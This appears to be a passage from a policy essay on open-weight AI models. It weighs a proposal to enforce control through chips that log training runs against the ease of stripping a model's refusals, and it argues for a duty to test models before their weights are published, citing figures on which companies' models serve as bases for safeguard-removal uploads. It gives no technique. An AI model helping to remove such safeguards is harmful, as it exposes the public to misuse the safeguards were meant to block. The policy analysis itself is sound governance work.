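*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes leaving weights available and moving control to the hardware. Chips could keep a secure record of training runs and limit how much computing an unverified user can do. This might catch someone training a powerful model from scratch, but it is poorly suited to dealing with people who remove a model's refusals, because that takes hardly any computing. Chips without these features would also remain in use for years.

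The arguments for open release count heavily against a duty that would effectively end it, but much less against a duty to test a model before publishing its weights. Testing what a hostile modifier could achieve would not drive anyone to unofficial copies, and it would delay most releases only briefly. The main weakness of a testing duty is that it needs support from several governments. 10a Labs reports that models from Chinese companies were the starting point for 55% of new uploads linked to removing safeguards in the second quarter of 2025, and for between 43% and 51% in each quarter since. If only Western governments required the tests, modifiers could choose a model whose developer had not done them.
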